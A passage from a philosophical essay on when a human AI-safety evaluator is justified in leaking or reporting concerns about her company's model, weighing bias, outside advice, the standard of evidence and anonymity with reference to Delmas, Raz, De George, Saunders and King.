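Delmas considered a similar worry about misguided leakers. She answered that past government leaks had mostly concerned serious matters, and that the risk is "next to null" if the leaker also tries lawful routes and minimises harm. This seems too optimistic, because a sincere evaluator could follow every procedure and still misread her results. She could also do great damage to an honest company without revealing anything dangerous.

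People can also be tempted to make excuses for staying silent. An evaluator who will lose her salary and shares if she speaks has at least as much reason to distrust her arguments for silence as her arguments for speaking, so she should apply the same checks to both.

In Raz's example of an exclusionary reason, Ann has to make an important investment decision after a long and stressful day, and her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the options. An evaluator who has just lost a promotion, or whose shares vest next month, has a similar reason not to rely on her judgement alone. If the danger is not too urgent, she could wait a week or ask someone with nothing at stake to go through the decision with her.

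Outside advice is most useful from someone who might disagree. A friend who already thinks the company is reckless will probably encourage her, and a journalist may want the story. A lawyer can tell her what the law permits, but may not be able to judge whether the model's instructions would work. An independent organisation of the kind Saunders described could check her evidence. Until one exists for her company, she may have to consult a lawyer and a technical expert separately, and describe the problem to the expert without revealing unnecessary details.

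She should also have evidence that would convince a neutral person, as De George required for a duty to go public. She can test this by writing down the company's best reply before she acts. If the company could plausibly say that the model's answers were useless to a weapon maker, she needs an expert's opinion on them first. She can then check that each fact she plans to reveal helps establish her claim. Saunders gave two examples of insiders who would fail this check. One fills a whistleblower form with intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping it will leak, and the other is invited to discuss safety work but complains about her manager.

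Whether she should also be ready to give her name is more controversial. Martin Luther King Jr. held that people who break unjust laws should do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". Openness discourages careless accusations, because the accuser has to answer for them. Delmas argued that anonymity can be justified because leakers face such severe penalties, though she acknowledged the common view that anonymity makes people suspicious of a leaker's motives. The FBI official known as "Deep Throat", who helped expose the Watergate scandal, stayed anonymous for more than 30 years.

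It would be unfair to make the evaluator ruin her career to prove she is sincere. But she can ask herself whether she would make the same accusation under her own name if nobody could punish her. If she would be embarrassed to have colleagues see how thin her evidence was, she isn't ready to make the accusation anonymously either. She can also give her name in confidence to the official who receives her report, so the official can question her about the tests without revealing her identity to the company.
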